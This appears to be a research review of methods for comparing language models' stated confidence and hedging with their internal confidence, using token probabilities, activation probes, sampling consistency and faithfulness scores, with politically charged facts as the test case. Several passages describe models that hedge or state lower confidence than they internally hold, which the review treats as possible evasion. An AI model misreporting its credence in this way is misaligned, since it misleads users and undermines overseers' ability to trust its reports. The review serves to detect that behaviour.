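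In the first stage, the model had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the token probability of its choice. They had adjusted the temperature on separate questions so that these probabilities matched accuracy as closely as possible. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels. The second stage repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of them and answered 69.1 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question. It abstained more often when its first-stage confidence was lower, and about half the time when that confidence was 77 percent.

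In the third stage, the researchers steered Gemma's activations along a confidence direction. Gemma abstained 66.5 percent of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 percent of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between abstaining and the real answers. Another quarter came from changing how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

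In the fourth stage, the researchers told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o was much more cautious than instructed. When its token confidence was 80 percent, it still abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent.

These experiments separate two reasons a model may not answer, low confidence and a high confidence threshold for answering. Only a high threshold counts as evasion under the definition used here, and GPT-4o had one on questions with no political charge. A model that hedges about vaccines may likewise have ordinary confidence but a higher threshold for that topic. This is an inference, because the task allowed only answering or abstaining, not hedging.

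### Two partial readings of one state

In these models, stated confidence and calibrated token confidence had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each improved predictions of abstention beyond what the other achieved alone. To see where the two measures came from, the researchers trained linear probes to predict them from Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. At the best layer, the probes accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence (R² = 0.39) and 58% of the variation in token confidence (R² = 0.58).

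The probes used largely different information to predict stated confidence and token confidence. Token confidence alone accounted for only about 0.12 of the 0.39 reached in predicting stated confidence, and adding the activations contributed the other 0.27. Adding the activations to stated confidence improved the prediction of token confidence by 0.45. With the activations already included, neither confidence measure noticeably improved the prediction of the other.

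Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that token confidence and stated confidence are both "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. Suppose, for illustration, that one part of this state reflects how far the answer is ahead of the alternatives, and another reflects how well it seems to fit the question on inspection. Token confidence might depend mostly on the lead and stated confidence mostly on the fit. An answer with a large lead and a poor fit would then have a high token probability and a low stated confidence, and each figure would accurately reflect the part it measures. For the warming claim, a token probability of 0.96 and a stated confidence of 0.70 would not by themselves mean that the model was misreporting its confidence.

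It is not surprising that activations predict both measures, since they contain much of what the network has computed, and a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In the line-break experiments, steering just before the answer had no effect on the stated rating, although those questions listed no options for the model to evaluate in advance. The activations were also not a better guide to the truth. A probe on them ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only 59 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

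A later experiment suggests that stated confidence also reflects whether a model will commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions, rated their confidence, and then decided whether to give each answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence was scored, as before, by the share of pairs it ranked in the right order. The score was on average 0.16 higher for separating answers the models gave from those they withheld than for separating right answers from wrong ones.

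Some difference of this kind would arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of accuracy, as long as the model withheld every answer below a cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision to commit (a median of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, or chance). So part of stated confidence measures the model's readiness to commit to an answer. This could matter a good deal for politically charged facts, because training a model to be careful about politics might lower that readiness, and with it the stated confidence, without changing the probability the model internally assigns to the claim.

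### A belief inferred from many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could explain a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case. They used no internal measurements. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

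The model received 16 prompts for each case. It had to give a probability in one, choose a probability category in two, and make a yes-or-no decision in the other 13. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, the model could be told to say yes if the probability was above one-third, that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet would win two points if the event occurred and lose one if it did not. Someone maximising the expected result should switch from no to yes at a probability of one-third in all three.

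Their statistical model gives each case a hidden belief z between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies randomly around z, and each decision j follows the rule

log-odds of "yes" to prompt j = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The values of α_j and β_j, which Smolin and Wilder estimate from other cases, determine the belief at which the model switches to "yes" and how sharply it does so. Because β_j must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For a new case, they infer z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. If a model's answers had no common basis, the predictions would fail.

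For the most capable models, the inferred beliefs ranked pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Smolin and Wilder then compared a belief inferred from all the other answers with one inferred from the stated probability alone. In the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive power, but in weak models it recovered much less. These percentages measure improvement over chance. For example, if the other answers gave 90 percent correct rankings and the stated probability gave 88, the stated probability would recover 38 of the 40 points above chance, or 95 percent.

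This is the best evidence so far that the probability a model states when asked can measure its credence, at least in the sense that it predicts what else the model will say and decide. The wording also changed the weaker models' decisions, but mostly not those of the strongest models. The weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule.

Asking a model for its confidence only once can still give a misleading answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability after each attempt. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had just written. Averaging over several attempts would reduce this problem.

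The method has a more serious problem with charged facts, because it tests whether a model's outputs agree with one another. If training had shifted a model's stated probabilities, bets and decisions about vaccines all towards the middle, the belief inferred from them would also be near the middle. The stated probability would match that belief closely, so the method could not distinguish consistent evasion from real doubt. The three areas also differ from charged facts because the prompt supplied the evidence for each case, whereas a model answers a question about the causes of warming mostly from its training.

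### Comparing the results with the smaller models

Recovering over 90 percent of predictive power is consistent with an average correlation of 0.135 across thirty models, because the two figures measure different things.

| Study | Models | Questions | Stated confidence compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 open models, mostly 3 to 14 billion parameters | Grammar, paraphrase, general knowledge and others | Token probability | Average correlation 0.135 |
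| Kumaran, Daw and colleagues | GPT-4o and three larger open models | Hard factual questions with four options | Calibrated token probability | Correlation about 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Kumaran, Daw and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | The same | Activations before the answer | R² of 0.39 |
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine models, up to GPT-5.6 | Diagnosis, Werewolf, experiment forecasts | The model's other answers | Over 90 percent of predictive power in the best models |

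Stated confidence correlates modestly with token probability in the larger models too. Smolin and Wilder didn't measure token probabilities, so a model could pass their test and still show a weak correlation. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the choice of measure.

The strength of the model also matters. Smolin and Wilder found large differences between weak and strong models when they used the same measure for both. Size alone is a poor guide, since the correlation tended to rise with size among Zhang and colleagues' base models but was flat or fell among the tuned ones. The correlation also weakens when scores bunch together. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy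 Misses* (2026), small open models stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities.

The tasks probably contributed as well. Kidney disease cases range from unlikely to nearly certain, so stated probabilities can vary, while a tuned model may have a token probability near 1 on most grammar questions. No study has tested the same models and questions against all of these measures, so how much each difference explains is unknown.

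### What a requested number can show about a hedge

Hedges that models add without prompting are a weak guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 percent of wrong answers carried no hedge, and the presence and strength of hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, barely above chance. The confidence models stated when asked scored 0.71 for Gemma on trivia in the line-break experiments, and between 0.51 and 0.77 in Kumaran's commitment study, depending on the model and the questions. Because the models and questions differed, these scores show at most a modest advantage for stated confidence over unprompted hedging.

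The number is also useful on charged facts because it has to be about a particular claim. An answer that "experts disagree" about warming doesn't indicate how likely it is that human activity is the main cause. If a strong model gives that claim a probability of 0.95 in a separate prompt, and makes decisions consistent with that number, the hedge probably doesn't reflect doubt. A probability of 0.60 would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect doubt or the same caution that produced the hedge.

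This use of the number depends on whether the training that produces hedges also changes stated probabilities. Training can change them. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p was its stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. After this training, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy barely changed. The training left the model's internal representations largely intact and mainly changed how the model converted them into a stated number.

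The same flexibility could allow training to make the number less faithful. Suppose a developer's raters disliked confident statements about politics, and this effectively subtracted 0.4p from the reward on those topics. The best number to state would then be q − 0.2, so a model with a 0.96 chance of being right would learn to say 0.76. This example is hypothetical, and no evidence shows that developers train stated probabilities this way. Training only the prose might leave the number unchanged, and an outsider who saw only the model's outputs would struggle to tell these cases apart.

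Nobody appears to have compared a model's free-text hedges with the probabilities it states on request for both charged facts and matched neutral ones. The nearest experiment is *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026), which used 12 claims about health science, including some on genetically modified food and 5G. Models chose one of seven positions from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree" and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. For two open models, Qi and Lerman compared that confidence with how concentrated the token probabilities were on one position. The two measures matched well for Llama-3.3-70B but differed substantially for Qwen3.5-9B.

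They were studying how models respond to persuasion, so they didn't measure hedging in free text or include neutral claims for comparison. Their measure of internal certainty also applies to the choice among seven positions rather than to the truth of the claim. A model that split its probability evenly between "Disagree" and "Strongly Disagree" would score only 0.64 for certainty, although it put no probability on the claim being true. If it stated a confidence of 0.95, the method would record a gap of 0.31 where there may be none.

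## Repeated sampling and the meaning of hedge words

Chatbots usually answer questions about climate change or vaccines in prose, without stating a numerical confidence. To compare that prose with a model's internal confidence, researchers have to convert the wording into a number. Most then compare that number with sampling consistency, which they can measure even when a company keeps its model's probabilities and activations private.

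### Scoring a hedge

The simplest way to detect hedging is to check each sentence against a list of hedge words. Yona and colleagues point out that this method treats "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" alike. It can also miss a sentence such as "Experts hold a range of views", which contains no "maybe" or "perhaps".

They instead define decisiveness as the probability a reader would give to a claim after seeing only the reply. Asking people to rate every reply would be slow, so a second language model, the judge, scores each one from 0 to 1. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked their judge against a 2023 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider of the probabilities people attach to 16 common phrases. Six of the phrases are shown here.

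| Phrase | Median reader | Middle half of readers | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.93 |
| "We believe" | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.75 |
| "Probably" | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.68 |
| "About even" | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.55 |
| "Unlikely" | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "Improbable" | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.12 |

The judge matches the median reader well, but readers differ a good deal. A quarter of them put "we believe" at 0.65 or lower and another quarter put it at 0.85 or higher. If a model has an internal confidence of 0.95 and writes "we believe", the gap is at least 0.30 for the first group and at most 0.10 for the second.

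The table shows a close match between averages, but the judge is less exact on individual texts. *MetaFaith* reports correlations with human ratings of 0.67 on short answers and 0.68 on 800 passages of various lengths, so the judge's scores account for a little under half of the variation in those ratings. All 16 phrases in the survey express a probability or a belief, and none reports a disagreement among experts. There is therefore no comparable check on how readers interpret reports of expert disagreement, the wording that matters most here.

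Researchers working with political prompts have also rated whole replies on a 1-to-5 hedging scale. These ratings are enough to compare how much a model hedges on two topics, but a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so it can't be subtracted from an internal confidence of 0.96.

### The faithfulness formula

Yona and colleagues score a reply by comparing the decisiveness d of each claim with its sampling consistency c:

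faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |d_i − c_i|

where n is the number of claims. Suppose a model writes: "The planet has warmed since 1950. Human activity is probably the main cause." The judge gives the first sentence a decisiveness of 0.95 and the second 0.70. The model's other samples are all consistent with the first sentence, and 95 percent are consistent with the second. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.25, their mean is 0.15, and the reply scores 0.85.

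The formula has two drawbacks for studying evasion. It ignores direction, so a model that overstates a shaky claim by 0.25 gets the same score as one that understates a solid claim by 0.25. Only the second could be evading, so researchers need the signed difference, c − d. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single important hedge. If the model added eight plain sentences about thermometers and ice cores, each with no gap, the score would rise from 0.85 to 0.97 even though the hedge about the cause stayed the same. Replies to political questions are often long, so it makes sense to score the disputed claim separately.

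### Why the aggregate score conditions on confidence

A model's average faithfulness over a set of questions depends partly on how hard the questions are. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of about 1 on every question, so its average faithfulness is its mean confidence. It would score 0.95 on easy questions and 0.55 on hard ones without changing its behaviour.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort replies into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and give every bin equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 if its replies fall in all ten bins. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence.

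That baseline is too low for some kinds of wording. If a model's confidence levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they are on average 0.25 away from 0.5, so a model that hedged every answer to a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75. A prompt that makes a model hedge more can therefore raise the score a lot without improving the match between hedging and confidence on individual answers.

The bins are also a problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* that a model's confidence often stays within a narrow range, which leaves many bins empty or nearly empty. Their revised score covers only the range the model uses and puts the same number of replies in each bin. This makes the estimate more stable, but a model that hedges every reply equally can score even higher on it. If confidence were spread evenly from 0.6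 to 1, a decisiveness of 0.8 on every reply would score 0.90.

We expect internal confidence to be high on nearly every question about well-established charged facts, so an aggregate over the full range of confidence isn't very useful. A better summary is the average signed gap among high-confidence claims, calculated separately for charged and neutral questions.

### From measuring faithfulness to training for it

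When Yona and colleagues introduced the score in 2024, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions, including PopQA, which asks about obscure people, books and films. With an ordinary prompt the models didn't hedge at all, even when their samples contradicted one another, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but adding worked examples to the prompt brought it back down to 0.53. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging.

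*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, including mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models had average faithfulness scores between 0.36 and 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Methods designed to improve calibration could make faithfulness much worse. One cut GPT-4o-mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13.

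The researchers' own method was a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. In it, they told the model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 with a simple prompt to 0.75, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. The largest improvement in any comparison was 61 percent, and human raters preferred the new replies to those from the simple prompt 83 percent of the time.

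It is less clear that the prompt made models better at matching their hedges to their confidence. When the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept only the hedging examples, GPT-4o-mini still reached 0.68 or 0.69. Across the four models they tested this way, the examples alone produced about half to three-quarters of the gain. Since a constant medium hedge would score 0.75, some of the improvement may have come from models hedging more in general.

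Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models instead of prompting them. They first taught each model to write a confidence figure after every sentence. In reinforcement learning, the model then produced several answers to each question, and the training reinforced the answers that earned more reward. Most of the relevant reward came from matching the stated figures to sampling consistency, with further rewards for accuracy, calibration and format.

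The new element was that the model also predicted how faithful each of its answers would turn out to be. If P is the predicted score and F the measured one, the quality of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

For answers with above-average faithfulness, the training multiplied the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. An answer with F = 0.9 and P = 0.8 would get a multiplier of 1.99, and one with F = 0.9 and P = 0.2 would get 1.51. The model therefore learned most from faithful answers that it had also rated as faithful. Finally, a separate model replaced the figures with suitable hedges.

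Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, using the revised aggregate score.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No faithfulness training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback, stated figures | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With metacognitive feedback, after rewriting as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

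GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, both with the *MetaFaith* prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped Qwen on the type of question it had trained on but not on several others, whereas the new method worked on all ten datasets. These scores are unlikely to come from constant hedging, because on PopQA the trained models' stated confidence tracked their sampling consistency across the range from low to high.

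This result shows that small models can learn to report their own consistency, but not that the method would reveal what a model has withheld on a politically charged fact. If a model wrote "experts disagree" in every sample, the faithfulness reward would teach it to state high confidence in that sentence. The accuracy reward could correct this only if the developer had an answer key that marked the sentence wrong.

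### Sampling from reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, and two chains for the same question may have no steps in common. Gani and colleagues dealt with this by restarting the model partway through. At up to 20 points in each chain, they gave the model the question and all the steps so far, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the step it had originally written at that point. They compared this count with one estimate from token probabilities and another that combined token probabilities with activations.

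The three confidence estimates often differed on the same text. For QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, average confidence was 0.61 from token probabilities, 0.70 from sampling and 0.82 from the combined method. The wording had an average decisiveness of 0.55, so the model appeared to hedge slightly too much or far too much depending on the estimate. Some of this disagreement comes from how the researchers scaled the token-based estimate. It has no natural upper limit, so they divided it by eight and capped it at 1, and a different divisor would have given a different confidence score.

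Restarting partway through the model's reasoning would need care on political questions. If an early step reads "This is a sensitive topic, so I should present both sides", every continuation starts from that decision. The later steps would probably look very consistent, but that would reflect the decision to be balanced rather than the model's credence in either side.

### What a hedge word indicates in one model

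All these scores depend on how people read hedges. A model might use hedges consistently but differently from people, for example by saying "possibly" only when its confidence is about 0.8. Readers would then underestimate its confidence, but anyone who knew the model's habits could correct for them.

Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families and 11 datasets, which covered trivia, exam questions, school science, common misconceptions and detecting false statements. They prompted the models for a short answer with a precise hedge and no more than one hedging phrase per sentence. Another model extracted the hedges and merged near-identical ones. For each sentence, they drew 20 more replies to the question and measured how consistent the replies were with the sentence. They averaged this consistency over all sentences containing a given hedge and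 called the result the hedge's *marker internal confidence*. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker, and left out any phrase that appeared fewer than ten times.

Here are some of the averages for Qwen3-32B:

| Hedge | Obscure trivia (PopQA) | Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | Exam questions (MMLU) | School science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
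| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

A model's internal confidence when it hedges depends more on the subject of the question than on the hedge word. For example, models have higher internal confidence when they say "possibly" on a school science question than when they say "probably" on a trivia question. In most of the 13 models, the average confidence attached to a hedge was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so a hedge partly reflects how easy the whole set of questions is.

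To measure stability within a task, Liu and Cohan calculated each hedge's average consistency on one part of a dataset and used it to predict the consistency of sentences in another part. The mean error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they used averages from one dataset to predict consistency in another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5 had the largest increase, from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's hedges meant on trivia would misjudge its confidence on another kind of question by about a quarter of the scale. Qwen3-32B's error rose only from 0.11 to 0.13.

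A small error within a task is weaker evidence of a stable vocabulary than it seems. If nearly every school science answer has a consistency of about 0.9, the average for any hedge will predict the next sentence's consistency well, and the choice of hedge will add little to the prediction. The averages within each dataset were close together, with a standard deviation between 8 and 29 percent of their mean.

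The metacognitive prompt from *MetaFaith* made the bunching worse in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29 to 13 percent. So a prompt that brings a model's wording, as people read it, closer to its confidence can also make its hedges harder to tell apart by internal confidence.

### Why the ranking depends on unhedged sentences

Liu and Cohan tested whether hedges keep the same order from task to task, even if the confidence level behind each one changes. They ranked each model's markers by average confidence and correlated the rankings between datasets. With unhedged sentences included, the correlation was 0.83 for GPT-5 and at least 0.68 for most models. Without them, it fell in 11 of the 13 models, to 0.33 for GPT-5, 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

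A small example shows how one marker can have this effect. Suppose four hedges rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one dataset and 2, 4, 1, 3 on another. The rank correlation is 0. Adding unhedged sentences as a fifth item, which ranks above all four hedges on both datasets, raises the correlation to 0.5, even though the order of the hedges hasn't changed.

The four common words in the Qwen table keep their order, so the low overall figure for that model is probably due in large part to other phrases. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because its correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.80. For most models, though, the difference between hedging and not hedging is more reliable than the difference between one hedge and another.

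If training leads a model to hedge on political topics regardless of its confidence, the presence of a hedge no longer indicates how confident it is, and the choice of hedge word is a poor substitute measure. None of the 11 datasets was built around politically charged facts, so we don't know what level of confidence "likely" indicates when GPT-5 uses it about vaccines.

Models also often hedge answers they give consistently on neutral questions. For example, GPT-5 answered a trivia question with "It was likely Brent", and its samples were completely consistent with that answer. The median reader takes "likely" to mean a probability of 0.70, so the gap is 0.30 on a question with no political content. The prompt had asked for hedges, which may have encouraged this. Even so, a similar gap on a climate question wouldn't by itself be evidence of evasion.

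### Confidence in a sentence and credence in a claim

In another of Liu and Cohan's examples, Qwen3-32B wrote, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the sentence received an internal confidence of 1.00. The score doesn't show whether the model named Belgrade every time or expressed uncertainty every time, since both would be consistent with the sentence.

The same ambiguity is much more serious when a model reports a disagreement. Of the 20 illustrative answers to the warming question from earlier, 4 assert that human activity is the main cause, 15 say that experts disagree, and 1 denies the claim. Yona and colleagues' rule subtracts only the answers that contradict a statement. The rule in *MetaFaith* and in Liu and Cohan's experiments gives 1 to an answer that supports the statement, 0 to one that contradicts it, and 0.5 to one that does neither. Someone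 can believe both that human activity is the main cause and that experts disagree about it, so a careful judge would treat the 4 assertions and the 15 reports of disagreement as neither supporting nor contradicting each other.

| Statement | Only contradictions count | Unclear answers count as half |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause | 0.95 | 0.575 |
| Human activity is not the main cause | 0.80 | 0.425 |
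| Experts disagree about the cause | 1.00 | 0.875 |

The figures in the middle column can't be credences, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must sum to 1, and 0.95 and 0.80 don't. The rule works for trivia because almost every trivia answer takes a side. The right-hand column does sum to 1, but most of its 0.575 comes from counting each unclear answer as half a point. The 15 unclear answers contribute 7.5 of the 11.5 points. If all 20 answers had said that experts disagree, the claim and its denial would each get 0.5, whatever the model's credence.

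Both rules correctly assign high confidence to the sentence "Experts disagree about the cause". Sampling has measured how reliably the model produces that sentence, but it provides very little information about warming.

The faithfulness formula then gives a misleadingly high score. "Experts disagree about the cause" is an unhedged statement about experts, so a judge might give it a decisiveness of 0.95. With a consistency of 0.875, the reply scores 0.925. It scores the same when treated as an answer about warming, if a reader comes away with a probability of 0.50 for human activity and sampling gives 0.575. The score falls to 0.54 only when the illustrative token probability of 0.96 replaces the sampling figure.

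A softened assertion avoids this problem because the judge can separate the claim from the hedge. With "Human activity is probably the main cause", for example, the other samples either agree with the claim or contradict it. Sampling consistency is therefore a reasonable measure for charged facts when the model hedges with "probably", but a poor one when the model instead says what experts believe.

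### Possible remedies

One remedy is to score only the answers that take a side, which gives 0.80 here. However, only 5 of the 20 answers take a side, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.99. At this rate, a researcher would need about 400 samples to collect 100 answers that take a side. If 80 of those 100 were assertions, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.71 to 0.87.

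More samples wouldn't remove the selection problem, because the committed answers come from the quarter of cases in which the model departed from its usual reply, and they may not represent what it would have said in the other cases. Yona and colleagues and *MetaFaith* also exclude replies that give no answer, but such replies made up at most about 10 percent of their data, so excluding them could do little harm. When the exclusion removes 75 percent of replies, the researcher should report the commitment rate (0.25) alongside the share of assertions (0.80).

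A model nearly always gives a definite answer to a yes-or-no version of the question. Asking it this way takes much less work than collecting 400 open answers, and it makes clear which claim the figure is about. It also brings back the problems of forced choice, so the researcher still needs to ask about the opposite claim.

A researcher could also keep the question open-ended but supply the first words of the reply, such as "The main cause of warming since 1950 is", and sample the continuations. This borrows the idea of restarting a model partway through its text. The model can no longer begin with "Experts disagree", but it can still name any cause. It may just complete a familiar phrase, as models did with the sentences about Paris and dice, so the test should use several differently worded openings.

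"Experts disagree about the cause" is a factual claim that can be checked against evidence, so the most direct way to test this hedge may be to ask the model about the experts. Suppose 15 of a model's 20 open replies state that climate scientists are divided, but 19 of its 20 answers are "Yes" when a researcher asks whether most of them attribute recent warming mainly to human activity. The replies and answers conflict over the state of expert opinion, and the researcher doesn't have to infer a credence about warming from a statement about scientists. If the answers were "No" instead, the hedge would be mistaken but consistent with them.

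None of these checks shows that politics causes the hedge, so each needs a neutral comparison. A researcher could ask the same model, in the same format, for the main cause of ocean tides. Suppose it commits to an answer in all 20 open replies about tides but in only 5 of 20 about warming, while its yes-or-no answers are equally firm on both. The topics would then differ in how often the model commits, which sampling measures well, and not in which answer it favours when it does.

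## Truth probes on statements without a settled answer

Repeated sampling gives little information about a claim when the model declines to take a side in most of its answers. A truth probe avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to answer. However, researchers build probes from statements that almost nobody disputes, such as those about which country a city is in. They need a reason to think a probe's score means the same thing for a claim about vaccines or the climate.

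### Building a probe

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark set the pattern for much of the later work. They first looked for where in the network a model represents whether a statement is true. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. Swaps at the end of the statement were among those that moved the answer towards "TRUE", so they took activations from there.

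The rest follows the earlier method, where the direction is the average for true statements minus the average for false ones. Marks and Tegmark also subtract the average over all statements before computing a score. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the true statements average (2.0, 1.0) and the false ones (0.8, 0.5). The difference-of-means direction is (1.2, 0.5), and the overall average is (1.4, 0.75). A new claim with activations (2.9, 1.55) differs from the overall average by (1.5, 0.8). Its total is 1.2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2, which the logistic function converts to 0.90.

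Logistic regression instead adjusts the direction until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. If another feature of the sentences partly overlaps with truth in the activations, this fitting can tilt the direction away from the overlap to sort the training examples better. In the larger models, both methods classified new statements about equally well. They differed more when Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction moved the model's answer 85 percent of the way to its usual answer for true statements, compared with 33 percent for the logistic direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 81 and 61 percent.

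### Turning the score into a probability

A probe score of 0.90 cannot be read directly as a 90 percent probability. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) add that a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model is unsure or that the probe cannot separate true from false for that kind of statement.

Calibration requires a second set of labelled statements that were not used in training. A common method finds two numbers, a and b, so that σ(az + b) matches the share of true statements at each total z. If the best fit is a = 0.5 and b = 0, the total of 2.2 becomes σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75, so about three in four calibration statements with that total were true.

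The probe's probability depends on the share of calibration statements that are true. If half are true, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. If 80 percent are true, the same activations would imply odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of about 0.92. It isn't obvious which share is right for a politically charged claim.

A calibrated probe score also isn't necessarily the model's own credence. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), points out that training penalises the probe, but not the language model, for bad probabilities. If a model had a credence of 0.7 in every true statement and 0.3 in every false one, a well-trained probe would still give scores near 1 and 0, because those predict the labels best. The scores would be well calibrated but would misstate the model's credence in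 every statement.

### The coincidence objection

Levinstein and Herrmann mainly object that a probe may find a property that merely coincides with truth in the training set. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. Accuracy remained poor even after they added the original versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

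More negated examples might fix that failure, but other properties that coincide with truth are harder to rule out. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* lists several, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "accepted by the scientific community". Each fits a set of city statements about as well as truth does. Researchers can't easily separate these properties from truth by adding contested statements, because every training statement needs a label. The post's examples of unsuitable statements include the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment.

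A politically charged claim can be true and accepted by experts but disputed by much of the public. For example, scientists accept that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and they are right, but only about half of Americans believe it. A probe for "commonly believed" could give this claim a middling score even if the model assigned it full confidence.

A probe trained without labels can still track something other than truth. For example, *contrast-consistent search* requires a probe's scores for a statement and its negation to add up to one. But the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to one. Scoring both a claim and its opposite can therefore reveal a bad probe, but passing this check doesn't show that a probe tracks truth.

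### Replies to the objection

Marks and Tegmark trained some probes only on comparisons such as "fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" and their "smaller than" versions. In the two larger models, these probes correctly classified more than 95 percent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which have almost nothing in common with the training data. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, so the truth direction isn't just a measure of how probable the text is.

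They concede that they can't use simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Their list of city facts isn't entirely uncontroversial. It labels "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, which the Russian government has disputed since 2014. One sentence in a large set will barely affect the probe's direction, but this one would make a good test item.

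In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated statements rather than reusing old ones. A non-linear probe separated true from false as well as it had before. This suggests that the model's activations did contain the information and that Levinstein and Herrmann's trained probes failed to detect it.

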